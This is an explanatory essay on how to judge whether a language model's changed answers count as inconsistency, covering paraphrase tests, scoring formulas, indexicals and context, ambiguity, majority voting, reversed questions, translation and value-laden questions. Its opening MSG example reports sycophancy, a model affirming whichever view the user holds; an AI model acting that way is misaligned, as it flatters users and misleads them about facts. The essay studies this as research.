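# Which Contextual Variables Must Be Fixed Before an AI System's Changed Answers Count as Inconsistency

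## What a consistency test compares

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different answers when people ask what looks like the same question twice. Researchers who study this as a problem of consistency usually collect pairs of answers and count how many agree. It is harder to decide which pairs should have agreed, and many disputes about whether a model is inconsistent are about that decision.

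Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the problem with two prompts about monosodium glutamate (MSG), a food additive. One user writes that MSG is safe and just adds flavour, and asks the model to confirm this. The model agrees that MSG is totally safe. Another user writes that MSG is harmful and asks for confirmation, and the model agrees that one should not eat too much of it.

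At least three diagnoses fit. The replies may contradict each other, since one "yes" affirms that MSG is safe and the other that it is harmful. Pres and colleagues intend this diagnosis, and they blame sycophancy, a shift of the answer towards what the user appears to believe. But the change could also be a proper response to context. If the second user had mentioned a doctor's advice to cut down on sodium a few messages earlier, a warning about quantity would be good advice and would not conflict with telling somebody else that MSG is safe. Or the change could be random variation, because chatbots normally pick their words partly by chance, and the first user might have got a different reply by asking again.

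Two claims contradict each other if they cannot both be right. Inconsistency is a fault in a system that endorses two contradictory claims. Answers are unstable if they change with something that gives no reason for a different answer, whether or not one speaker endorses them all.

Any of these can occur without the others. A model that writes the opening speech for each side of a debate produces contradictory claims, but it need not endorse either speech. A model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece under one wording and Bulgaria under another is unstable, but both answers are right. A model can also contradict itself while giving stable answers, for instance by always answering yes to both "Is A left of B?" and "Is B left of A?". *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports contradictions on tasks of about this difficulty, such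 as comparing points on a line and reasoning about a family tree. There were many in small models, and some even in DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which were then among the strongest available.

### What goes into an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, write the simplest version of the procedure like this:

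ỹₜ = argmax log p_θ(yₜ = v | c; ỹ₍<ₜ₎), taken over all tokens v in the vocabulary

The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the context c and the tokens generated so far, ỹ₍<ₜ₎. The program appends the most probable token and repeats this until the model produces an end-of-text marker.

The θ in the formula stands for the weights, the very large set of numbers that training has produced. They are the same for every user until the developer changes the model. The context c is all the text the model has when it starts its reply. In a chatbot, this consists of the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, followed by the session, which is the conversation so far, and then the user's latest message. Users can see the session and their own message but often not the system prompt, so two people who type identical words may be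 sending the model quite different inputs.

Replies can vary by chance because of how each token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Many products instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Since each token depends on the ones before it, a single unlikely draw near the start can change the rest of the reply.

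In theory, a model with the same weights and the same context gives the same answer every time under greedy decoding. If two answers differ, the difference must come from the weights, the sampling, or some part of the context, which includes more than the user's wording.

### The paraphrase test

Consistency tests that vary the wording of a question predate today's chatbots. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and related models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. The paper calls a model consistent if its predictions for near-paraphrases, which are rewordings meant to ask the same question, don't contradict each other. In the paper's example, one sentence says that the sitcom *Seinfeld* "originally aired on" a blank, and another says that it "premiered on" a blank. A model that fills in NBC in the first and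 ABC in the second is inconsistent by this definition.

The score is a share of pairs. A fact with n wordings yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and

consistency = (number of matching pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Four wordings make six pairs. If three wordings produce NBC and one produces ABC, the three pairs that include the ABC answer don't match, so the score is 50% even though three quarters of the answers are right.

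Elazar and colleagues wrote and checked 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. The best model, a large version of BERT, scored 61% for consistency and 48% for accuracy. They kept the two measures separate because a program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact scored 100% for consistency but 23% for accuracy.

The pairwise formula does not determine which differences count as inconsistency, so the team had to decide this before running any model. They left out kinds of fact with several right answers, such as which countries share a border. They limited the models to a list of candidate answers, because a model may otherwise complete "aired on" with "tv", which is reasonable English but does not name a network. They also noted that giving a city as someone's birthplace in one answer and its country in another is not a contradiction.

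Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran a more recent version on 13 models that answer in free text, using factual and mathematical questions. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, and kept the rest only if they passed two checks for unchanged meaning, one by a language model and one by a separate filter. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. With sampling switched off, accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points between wordings, but up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, taking the majority result across wordings lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while 40% of the sets held more than one kind of result.

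For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted answers as conflicting when their grades differed. A refusal and a correct answer therefore count as a conflict, though a refusal contradicts nothing, and two different wrong answers count as agreement. The figure is good evidence that success depends on wording, but weaker evidence of how often the models contradict themselves. The models are also old by now, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

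### A general form

Pres and colleagues put tests like these into one formula. Let x₁ and x₂ be two inputs and y₁ and y₂ the model's outputs. R is a relation that may or may not hold between the inputs, and S a relation that may or may not hold between the outputs. Then

φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and the arrow means "if … then". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so φ is −1 when the inputs stand in relation R but the outputs do not stand in relation S, and 0 otherwise. A pair of inputs outside R therefore never counts against the model, whatever the model answers.

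With sampling on, the relevant quantity is the average of φ over many draws. Suppose a model answers NBC nine times in ten and ABC otherwise, under both *Seinfeld* wordings. Two independent answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the average φ is −0.18. Sending the *same* wording twice also gives −0.18, so the rewording adds nothing to the penalty.

The most familiar choice of R and S gives an invariance, which requires that a given change to the input leave the answer unchanged. This is written f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model and g is the change. In the MSG example, R holds between two messages that ask the same thing but reveal different user opinions, and S holds between two answers that mean the same thing. The two messages satisfy R if we read both as asking whether MSG is safe. The replies fail S because one endorses "safe" and the other "harmful", and the score is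 −1.

Pres and colleagues also sketch a pair of replies that should pass. The first user is told that yes, MSG is safe, but too much of it is still not good. The second is told that research actually shows MSG to be safe. A program that compared only the opening words would fail this pair and pass the faulty one, in which both replies start with "yes". The good pair would also fail if S required strict sameness of meaning, since only one of its replies contains the warning. It passes if S requires the same verdict on safety, so choosing S takes some judgement as well.

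When the answer should change with the input, the requirement is an equivariance, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), which means that a change g to the input should produce a corresponding change g′ in the output. In an example from Pres and colleagues, developers train a model to accept the statement that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Here R holds when the two statements contradict each other, and S holds when the two verdicts do. Answering "true" and "false" gives 0, while answering "true" to both gives −1, even though the answer stayed the same.

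The rule that a model must give opposite verdicts on two contradictory statements works here because training has fixed the first statement as true. Otherwise, both statements could be false. "*Seinfeld* premiered on ABC" and "*Seinfeld* premiered on CBS" contradict each other, but a well-informed model rejects both because the show premiered on NBC. A test that required opposite verdicts would penalize the model for answering correctly. For contradictory statements in general, a test can require only that the model not accept both.

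A model may do well on one kind of requirement and badly on the other. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for giving personality questionnaires to language models, includes 38 pairs of similar items, such as taking charge and trying to lead others, and 73 pairs of opposed items, such as distrusting people and trusting what people say. The models gave similar ratings to similar items but struggled to give opposite ratings to opposed ones. A habit of agreeing with any statement would produce this pattern, and a test made only of paraphrases would not reveal that habit.

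### Choosing R

In this framework, an input can include everything in the context, so choosing R means specifying which parts of the context must stay the same, which may vary, and how that variation should affect the answer. Pres and colleagues give two contrasting examples.

The first consistency test splits the input into a chat history b, which reveals something about the user's background, and a query q. The tester replaces b with a history b′ that reveals a different background, and leaves q and everything relevant to the task unchanged. Ideally, the model's answers have nearly the same probabilities as before, P(· | b, q) ≈ P(· | b′, q). If the probabilities shift, the model is treating people differently for no good reason.

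The second example concerns models that adapt to the values of different groups of users. Each group g has a set of principles C_g. Two users with the same profile should get answers that agree on the substance. For users from different groups, though, wherever the principles prescribe different behaviour, each answer must satisfy the user's own principles and *not* those of the other group. Identical answers would now be the failure. (Pres and colleagues add that the profile should come from the user's stated preferences and never from a guess based on protected attributes such as race.)

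So when the person asking changes, a different answer can be a fault under one R and required under another. Which R applies depends on the question. A user's sex has no bearing on the capital of Australia, but it does affect the normal range for haemoglobin in a blood test. The formula takes R as given, so every consistency score depends on someone's prior judgement about relevance, even when the score is a plain percentage.

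Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that their approach only moves the difficulty to choosing the relations. They reply that specifying a relation between answers is often easier than specifying the right behaviour directly, and that a language model can help by judging whether two responses agree. This seems right for paraphrases, because most people can tell that two questions about which network first aired a sitcom mean the same thing, even if they don't know the answer. The reply is less convincing for a user's circumstances, where judging whether a detail matters may take the same expertise as answering the question. They also concede that enforcing consistency could hurt on tasks that require sensitivity to context, and they leave open when it would make a model harmfully rigid.

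### How many things go by the name

R and S can be chosen in many ways, and the literature uses "consistency" for many properties. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2019 to 2025 and finds no agreed definition. Some papers define the term to suit their own study, others use a very broad definition or none at all, and some definitions contradict each other. Later work has added more uses of the term. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares how a model uses a concept when writing and when evaluating, and *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that their descriptions of themselves match what they do.

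| Name | What has to hold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Equivalent inputs get equivalent answers | Novikova and colleagues |
| Negational | Texts with opposite meanings get opposite verdicts | Novikova and colleagues |
| Symmetric | The verdict survives swapping two input texts | Novikova and colleagues |
| Transitive | If X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z | Novikova and colleagues |
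| Moral | Values do not conflict from one situation to another | Novikova and colleagues |
| Norm | Similar situations get the same norms | Novikova and colleagues |
| Factual | A summary does not contradict its source document | Novikova and colleagues |
| Cross-lingual | One query gets compatible answers in several languages | Novikova and colleagues |
| Hypothetical | The model can predict its own answer to another prompt | Chen and colleagues |
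| Compositional | The final answer survives putting the model's own intermediate answer into the question | Chen and colleagues |
| Conceptual | Writing and evaluating use a concept alike | *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* |
| Self-descriptive | The model's stated rules predict its behaviour | *Self-CTRL* |

Factual consistency, in the sense used for summaries, compares an answer with a document, so a single answer can fail. Hypothetical consistency instead concerns a model's knowledge of itself. Chen and colleagues asked models to pick out their own continuation of a Wikipedia passage from five options. The best of the four GPT-3 models in their main experiment chose correctly 26–31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is a poor result, but it does not show that the model made two incompatible claims about the world.

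The word "inconsistency" is used just as broadly. Novikova and colleagues list possible benefits of inconsistent output, including variety in creative work and adaptation to a user's needs. Under the definitions above, adapting to a real difference in need is not inconsistency.

### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in a way unrelated to these properties, giving the name "self-consistency" to a method for getting more right answers out of a model. The user prompts the model to reason step by step, samples many solutions to the same problem, and keeps the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

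Both senses are in current use. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Pres and colleagues presented self-consistency as a relation between answers to different inputs, while *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* used the word for a vote among sampled answers. A report that "self-consistency" improved results may therefore mean only that taking more samples helped.

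A lopsided vote is also uncertain evidence that the winning answer is right. Voting relies on wrong answers differing from one another while right ones agree, and this seems to hold less well for newer models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples from models with their reasoning mode switched on and off and their weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on.

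The vote repeats one input, so it can measure variation from sampling but not the effect of changing the wording, user or session. For example, the vote could be unanimous that MSG is safe across forty samples for the first user's message, and unanimous that it is harmful across forty samples for the second's.

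## Whether the two answers address the same question

On Friday afternoon, a user asks a company's chatbot "Is the office open now?", and the chatbot says yes. On Sunday, another user sends the same words and gets a no. Both answers can be right, because the first is about Friday and the second is about Sunday, but a program that compared them would record a reversal. To tell whether two answers contradict each other, a tester has to know what each one claims, which the wording alone often doesn't determine.

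### Character and content

Words such as "I", "you", "here" and "now" are indexicals. What they refer to can shift with the context of use, which includes the speaker, addressee, time, place and conversation. The philosopher David Kaplan developed the standard account of indexicals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* summarizes.

Kaplan distinguishes two kinds of meaning, character and content. An expression's character is its fixed linguistic meaning, which for "I" is roughly the rule that the word refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is what it contributes in a particular context of use. When Mary says "I am a philosopher", she claims that Mary is a philosopher, and when John says it, he claims that John is one. If only Mary is a philosopher, the sentence is true when she says it and false when he does.

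A sentence S therefore gets its truth value in two steps. With c for a context of use and w for a possible state of the world,

character of S, applied to c → content

content, applied to w → true or false

If two users send identically worded questions, a "yes" to one and a "no" to the other are certain to contradict each other only if the questions have the same content.

Different sentences can also have the same content. If Mary says "I am a philosopher" and John tells her "You are a philosopher", they are making the same claim. A chatbot that says on Friday "The office is shut today" and on Saturday "The office was open yesterday" has contradicted itself, but a search for a sentence and its negation would miss the contradiction.

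Philosophers have proposed tests for whether a sentence depends on context. One test counts a sentence as context-sensitive if one speaker could say it while another says its negation without the two contradicting each other. Another test, from Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore, is whether someone else can truthfully report what the speaker said by repeating the same words. If Smith says "I am hungry", Jones cannot truthfully report that "Smith said that I am hungry". Similarly, a tester who reads Friday's log on Sunday and writes "the chatbot said that the office is open now" misreports the answer.

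### What has to stay fixed

The present tense can make an answer depend on time even if nobody says "now". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* describes a note reading "I will return at 2:30" that someone puts on an office door and reuses the following week. Though the paper is the same, the second posting is a new utterance about a different afternoon. A chatbot that stores its reply to "Is the website down?" and resends it a week later does much the same thing. Some theorists hold that the tense adds a time to the content, while Kaplan allows a single content to be true at one time and false at another. On either view, a "yes" last week and a "no" today can both be right.

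The correct answer can also depend on place. The answer to "Can I turn right on a red light here?" is normally yes in Los Angeles and no in New York City. People talking face to face are in the same place, but a chatbot and its user are not, and "here" refers to the user's location.

The answer to "Is this sauce safe for me?" depends on who is asking. The chatbot may tell one user that the sauce is safe for them and tell another, who has mentioned a peanut allergy, that it isn't. Speakers often leave out the "for me" or "for you". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ready", "late" and "eligible" among the adjectives that allow such omissions (ready for what?), and "safe" seems to behave like them. Neither user who asked about MSG mentioned a medical condition, so both messages are most naturally read as asking whether it is safe for people in general, and the two replies address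 the same question. This would be much less clear if one user had asked about their own diet.

Words like "all" and "every" usually cover only the group that the speakers have in mind. When a teacher says "Every student has a pencil," she means the students in the class, while an exam supervisor means the students taking the exam. Similarly, a coding assistant can be correct in saying "All the tests passed" after running the tests for one file, and "Not all the tests passed" in another session after running those for the whole program.

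Ambiguous words are a different case, because they have several conventional meanings instead of a single rule that determines their referent in each context. The answer to "How much does a bat weigh?" is about a kilogram in a conversation about cricket and a few grams in one about pipistrelles. Ambiguity is easier to overlook when a word's senses are related, which linguists call polysemy. Asked "How long is this book?", a chatbot might tell someone building a shelf that it is 24 centimetres and tell a student that it is 300 pages.

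### How far the dependence reaches

Almost everyone accepts that "I" and "now" depend on context, but philosophers disagree about how many other expressions do. Suppose Susan is a philosopher and a professional basketball player. A speaker may call her tall on one occasion, meaning tall for a philosopher, and not tall on another, meaning for a basketball player. Contextualists about "tall" say that the word's content has changed. Others say that "tall" always has the same content, and that an unspoken element of the sentence supplies the comparison group. Minimalists deny that the content of the sentence varies at all. On their view, "Every student has a pencil" literally concerns every student in the universe, and a teacher who says it is using it to assert something narrower.

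The choice between these theories matters less for a consistency test if the tester compares what the speakers *assert*, since all three camps can agree that the teacher and the exam supervisor assert different things. If the minimalists are right, comparing literal contents would be a mistake, because the literal content of the coding assistant's "all the tests passed" would be false in every session.

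The dispute affects how a tester can screen questions. A tester can simply look for context-dependent words if there is only a short list of them, but if contextualists are right, no list will be enough. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) discusses the philosopher Charles Travis's example of a plant whose brown leaves somebody has painted green. "The leaves are green" would be true of this plant on some occasions and not on others. A chatbot could reasonably say yes to a photographer who needs something green in the picture and no to a botanist identifying the species, even though the sentence contains none of the usual indexicals apart from its tense.

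Grindrod asks what transformers, the type of network behind current language models, suggest about this dispute. A transformer first assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers learned in training that is the same wherever the word occurs. It then repeatedly replaces each vector with one that draws on the surrounding words. In simplified form,

new vector for word i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from word j, and the weight aᵢⱼ reflects how relevant word j is to word i, according to a comparison the model has also learned. The weights for each i add up to 1.

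This procedure changes the vector of practically every word, and nothing in the starting vectors limits the changes to indexicals. Grindrod takes this as support for contextualism. But the starting vectors already carry recognizable meaning. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "cattle" and "bike", and those of "rock" include both "stone" and "punk". Grindrod therefore rejects the most radical form of contextualism, which holds that a word's standing meaning is the wrong sort of thing to be part of a claim, and takes the middle position that words have standing meanings which context nearly always modifies.

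The argument assumes that language models really interpret text, or at least that they are useful scientific models of something that does. Even if that is true, a tester can't use it to determine which questions are the same. Grindrod notes that the vectors for "Birds fly" differ depending on whether "London is the capital of England" comes before it, though the claim about birds is surely the same in both cases. A change inside the network is therefore poor evidence that the question has changed, and the tester still has to judge this from the conversation.

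### Questions with several defensible answers

A question can have several possible answers even if all its words are clear. An example is "What comes after 7, 11, 15?" The rule 4x + 3 gives these numbers for x = 1, 2 and 3, and the next number is 19. The rule 3x | 3, where the bar stands for an operation on binary digits called "bitwise or", gives them for x = 2, 3 and 4, and the next number is 15.

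*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) used such sequences to test OpenAI models. One prompt asked for the next number, and a separate prompt asked for the rule. The instructions listed the permitted types of rule, so the model could in principle detect that more than one fitted. A pair of answers counted as consistent if the model's rule produced both the sequence and the model's own next number. With greedy decoding, average consistency was 67% for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Models with the same accuracy that picked at random among the valid answers would have scored between 8.5% and 15%.

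These models therefore mostly used one reading for both answers, without having their other answer in context. But for text-davinci-003, the only model whose probabilities the team could inspect, another correct continuation usually ranked above all the wrong ones, so random sampling would sometimes have produced it instead.

Whether a mismatch in this test is a contradiction depends on how the prompts are worded. They contain the phrase "the code that generates the above sequence", which suggests that there is exactly one rule. On that reading, "the next number is 19" and "the rule is 3x | 3" cannot both be right, even though each is a reasonable guess. If the wording had been "*a* rule that fits" and "*a* possible next number", both answers would be correct.

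In one variation, Bartsch and colleagues told the models to choose at random whenever several rules fitted. Independent random choices ought to differ quite often, so a mismatch would then be no fault at all. The share of matching answers hardly changed, which looks more like a failure to follow the instruction than like a virtue. (In fairness, greedy decoding leaves a model with no randomness to use.)

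Two defensible answers to an underspecified question don't always contradict each other. They don't if the question has several true answers, like a request to name a neighbour of Greece. They also don't if each answers a different reading of an ambiguous question, although a model that switches readings for no reason is still unstable. But if the question presupposes a single answer and the evidence doesn't settle which one, two different answers do contradict each other, however reasonable each is. A model can avoid this contradiction by saying that the evidence fits more than one answer.

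### When a rewording keeps the question

Testers who paraphrase a question have to make sure that the new wording still means the same thing. Few pairs of sentences are strictly equivalent, so Elazar and colleagues required only that their "quasi-paraphrases" express the same thing for practical purposes. To check their *Seinfeld*-style patterns, they had graduate students judge 156 candidate pairs, mixed with 61 pairs that were not paraphrases. The students' judgements matched the intended ones for 95.5% of the candidate pairs and 98.3% of the non-paraphrases.

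Elazar and colleagues left seven kinds of fact out of the consistency score because several answers are right. For these they reported "determinism", meaning whether the model returns the same result each time. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) also treats these kinds of fact separately, but uses the term "plausibility".

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, loosened the requirement further. In one task, the model judges whether new information makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, a man stands at a supermarket checkout, the conclusion is that he is smiling, and the new information is that he got a discount. The team accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase, although it says more than the original, because it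 describes the same situation and has the same effect on the conclusion.

The team rejected other rewordings that might look harmless. One item concerned whether it is okay to cancel a job interview because you are too lazy to get out of bed. A worker changed this to feeling too sick to get up, which could easily reverse the right answer. One author checked all 7,782 paraphrases by hand. The team had also tried automatic equivalence checks but found them too strict for this purpose.

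This method keeps the right answer the same but can slightly change the question. If a model changes its verdict between "got a discount" and "saved 10% with a coupon", at least one verdict is wrong, but the two need not contradict each other because they are about slightly different information.

### Computing consistency from accuracy

Srikanth and colleagues group all the paraphrases of one problem together and write θ for the model's accuracy within the group. Paraphrastic consistency is the probability that two answers from the same group are both correct or both incorrect:

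P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

E stands for the average over all groups. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. The first gets every wording right for four problems in five and every wording wrong for the fifth, so its P_C is 1. The second gets four wordings in five right for every problem, so its P_C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the lowest value possible at this accuracy. A benchmark with one wording per problem cannot distinguish the two models.

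RoBERTa, a model related to BERT that the team trained for these tasks, had an accuracy of 81.5% and a P_C of 86.3% on one of the four datasets. The lowest possible P_C at that accuracy is about 70%. By the formula, differences in wording accounted for a little under half of the variation in whether RoBERTa was right, and differences in problem difficulty accounted for the rest. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was also more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones, so tests that use only machine-written paraphrases may make models look more consistent than they are.

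Each of these tasks has two possible answers, so two wrong answers are always the same. With open questions, P_C counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as the grading in Faghih and colleagues does.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) uses a third measure. The model answers each of k paraphrases with greedy decoding, and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one. The choice of measure makes a large difference. In the earlier *Seinfeld* case, with three answers of NBC and one of ABC, half of the pairs match, P_C is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, and 75% of the answers match the most common one.

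Flouro and Chadwick, who work for a company that sells a compression method, report that compression raised the score of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 23.8% to 55.9% by their measure. They acknowledge that some of the variation on mathematical questions was in the format of the answers. Their best illustration is also a reason for caution about their measure, because the compressed model, when asked for the largest planet in ten different wordings, answered six times that it was the sun.

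### What recent paraphrase tests find

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the effect of wording from that of random sampling by giving four models seven wordings of each question and drawing five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the disagreement rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within one wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

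The wording also made a difference under greedy decoding, but repeated runs of a single wording still disagreed in 0.2–4.9% of cases. A 3% disagreement between paraphrases could therefore occur without any effect of wording.

When rewording a question changes a model's answers, they usually don't vary widely. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested four-option multiple-choice questions with five added paraphrases of each. Most models changed some answers but rarely gave more than two different answers to the same question. Faghih and colleagues found that models often got at least one wording of a question right, and concluded that they have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. That is plausible, though a model that guesses is also more likely to get at least one wording right when there are more of them.

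### Reversed questions

A tester can reverse a question instead of rewording it. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, gave models a problem with several candidate answers and asked for the correct ones in one prompt and the incorrect ones in another. These are different questions, but the answer to one determines the answer to the other.

In one example, the problem is to find the largest whole number n for which 101n² is at most 10,000, and the options are 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly picked 9. When asked for the incorrect options, it listed 9, 10 and 11, which plainly contradicts its first answer.

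The score compares two sets. D contains the options that the model lists as correct, and K contains those that it does *not* list as incorrect:

score = 1 − 2|D ∩ K| / (|D| + |K|)

The bars stand for the number of options in a set, and D ∩ K contains the options that are in both. In the example, D is {9} and K is {7, 8}, so they share no options and the score is 1, the worst possible. If GPT-4 had listed only 10 and 11 as incorrect, K would be {7, 8, 9} and the score 0.5, although the model would not have called any option both correct and incorrect. It would only have left 7 and 8 off a list that was meant to be complete. The measure therefore counts both contradictions and omissions.

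The average scores, multiplied by 100, ranged from about 40 for GPT-4 to about 80 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They measure overlap between sets, not the percentage of questions on which a model contradicted itself. The scores barely changed over five repeated runs, so chance doesn't explain them.

Some of the trouble seems to come from misunderstanding the reversed question. Across the six models, higher scores correlated with more errors on a separate test of negation (0.67, though six models is a very small sample). GPT-4's score on one benchmark also improved when the prompt added that incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones. If a model misreads "incorrect", its two lists do not answer the questions the tester intended. This is still a fault, but more one of comprehension than of conflicting beliefs about the mathematics.

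When Ahn and Yin only reworded or repeated the question, several of the weaker models appeared more consistent than GPT-4. These models had often failed to give any valid answer, and the analysis had counted their empty outputs as agreement.

### Translation

A translation is a paraphrase in another language. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) studies both using Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents it. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, so somebody who doesn't know they are the same object may reasonably believe something of one and deny it of the other. A model could likewise have reason to treat two wordings differently if it didn't recognize that they meant the same thing. To rule this out, Ohmer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the paraphrases and translations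 itself, then asked it both versions in separate prompts.

They also sent the same English prompt twice to see how much of the disagreement came from sampling. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, answers to identical prompts matched 88.9% of the time, while answers to an English paraphrase matched those to the original only 61.5% of the time. Asked who won the women's bronze medal in 1988, the model gave incompatible answers, naming Brigitte Oertli under one wording and Karin Dedler under the other.

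For translations, part of the disagreement may reflect weaker skills in the other language. GPT-3.5 was far better at adding spelled-out numbers in English than in German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish. If a model is right 90% of the time in one language and 60% in another, its answers can match on at most 70% of the questions. Ohmer and colleagues accounted for this ceiling and still found consistency below it on every task they compared. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but both controls would be just as useful with a new one.

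### Questions about values

A translator can usually keep the claim fixed for facts like these, but this is harder for questions about values, where small changes of wording can change what is being asked. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked large models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open formats, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

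The researchers read all their English paraphrases and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics. One original question was whether the government should provide undocumented immigrants with a path to citizenship, and its paraphrase was whether doing so is the government's responsibility. Someone can consistently think a government should do something it has no duty to do. The researchers did not check paraphrases in the other languages this way, so some of the apparent inconsistency in those languages may come from paraphrases that changed the question.

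The models were fairly consistent on all four comparisons. On controversial US topics in English, they were about as consistent as 165 human participants, or more so. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

Moore and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities for the options shifted, so a drop from 90% to 60% support counts as a change even though the top answer stays the same. They also compared answers to related questions, but discarded "education reform" as a topic because it combined a question about whether schools need reform with one about whether standardized tests work. Questions on euthanasia are presumably more closely related, but someone might still support it in one situation and oppose it in another without contradiction.

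Newer evidence also suggests that wording has little effect on average. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gives models choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, when the dog is healthy and wearing a waterproof coat. Two judges vetted each paraphrase, and either could exclude it. On 262 matched prompts, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it prioritised the dog or its counterpart in other scenarios.

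That result concerns overall rates, and like the accuracy figures in Faghih and colleagues, these can stay steady while individual answers change.

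## When two answers cannot both be right

A tester who knows what two answers claim still cannot reliably detect a contradiction by checking whether the system accepts a claim in one answer and rejects it in the other. This obvious check goes wrong even in simple cases, and philosophers have found it hard to repair. It is least reliable for words such as "likely", which a chatbot may apply on Monday and withhold on Friday because it has seen more evidence in between.

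Much of the relevant work comes from a debate about what it takes for two people to disagree. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) considers three criteria for disagreement and finds counterexamples to each. The criteria also apply to one speaker at two times, so a tester can apply them to two answers from the same chatbot.

### Three criteria

Two parties meet the simplest criterion, Accept/Reject, if one accepts a proposition that the other rejects. A proposition is the content of a claim, and accepting it can mean asserting or believing it.

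Suppose one person says at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and another denies at 3 p.m. that Joe is sitting. If a proposition can be true at one time and false at another, as Kaplan allows, the second person has rejected the same proposition the first accepted. But they don't disagree, because Joe may have stood up in between.

Someone might reply that every proposition includes its time, so these are two different propositions. MacFarlane therefore adds an example that doesn't involve time. Jane, who lives in the actual world, asserts that Mars has two moons. June, her counterpart in a possible world where Mars has three, denies it, and each is right about her own world. MacFarlane (2014) later conceded in *Assessment Sensitivity* that it is hard to have stable intuitions about this case, and he put little weight on it. A chatbot comes closest to June's position when a user asks it to imagine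 that Mars has three moons and it then denies that Mars has two.

In both examples, the circumstances of each act matter as well as its content. MacFarlane calls an acceptance accurate if the proposition is true in the circumstances relevant to judging that act, and a rejection accurate if the proposition is false in those circumstances. For "Joe is sitting", the relevant circumstances are the world and time of the assertion or denial. If Joe was sitting at 2 p.m. and standing at 3 p.m., the assertion at 2 p.m. and the denial at 3 p.m. were both accurate.

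The next criterion, Not Both Accurate, still requires the two acts to share a proposition, and also requires at least one of them to be inaccurate. Suppose Socrates is sitting at noon and also at midnight. At noon Mary accepts that Socrates is sitting, and at midnight Tom rejects the same proposition. Tom is wrong, so the pair meets the criterion, even though his mistake is about midnight and Mary's claim was only about noon.

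Can't Both Be Accurate is stricter and requires that the two acts *could not* both have been accurate. This gives the right result for Mary and Tom, because Socrates might have stood up before midnight. It fails for propositions that are true whatever happens. Suppose Mary accepts at noon that the number of flies in the room is odd or even, and Tom rejects this at midnight. Tom's rejection cannot be accurate, so the two acts cannot both be accurate, even though they concern different times.

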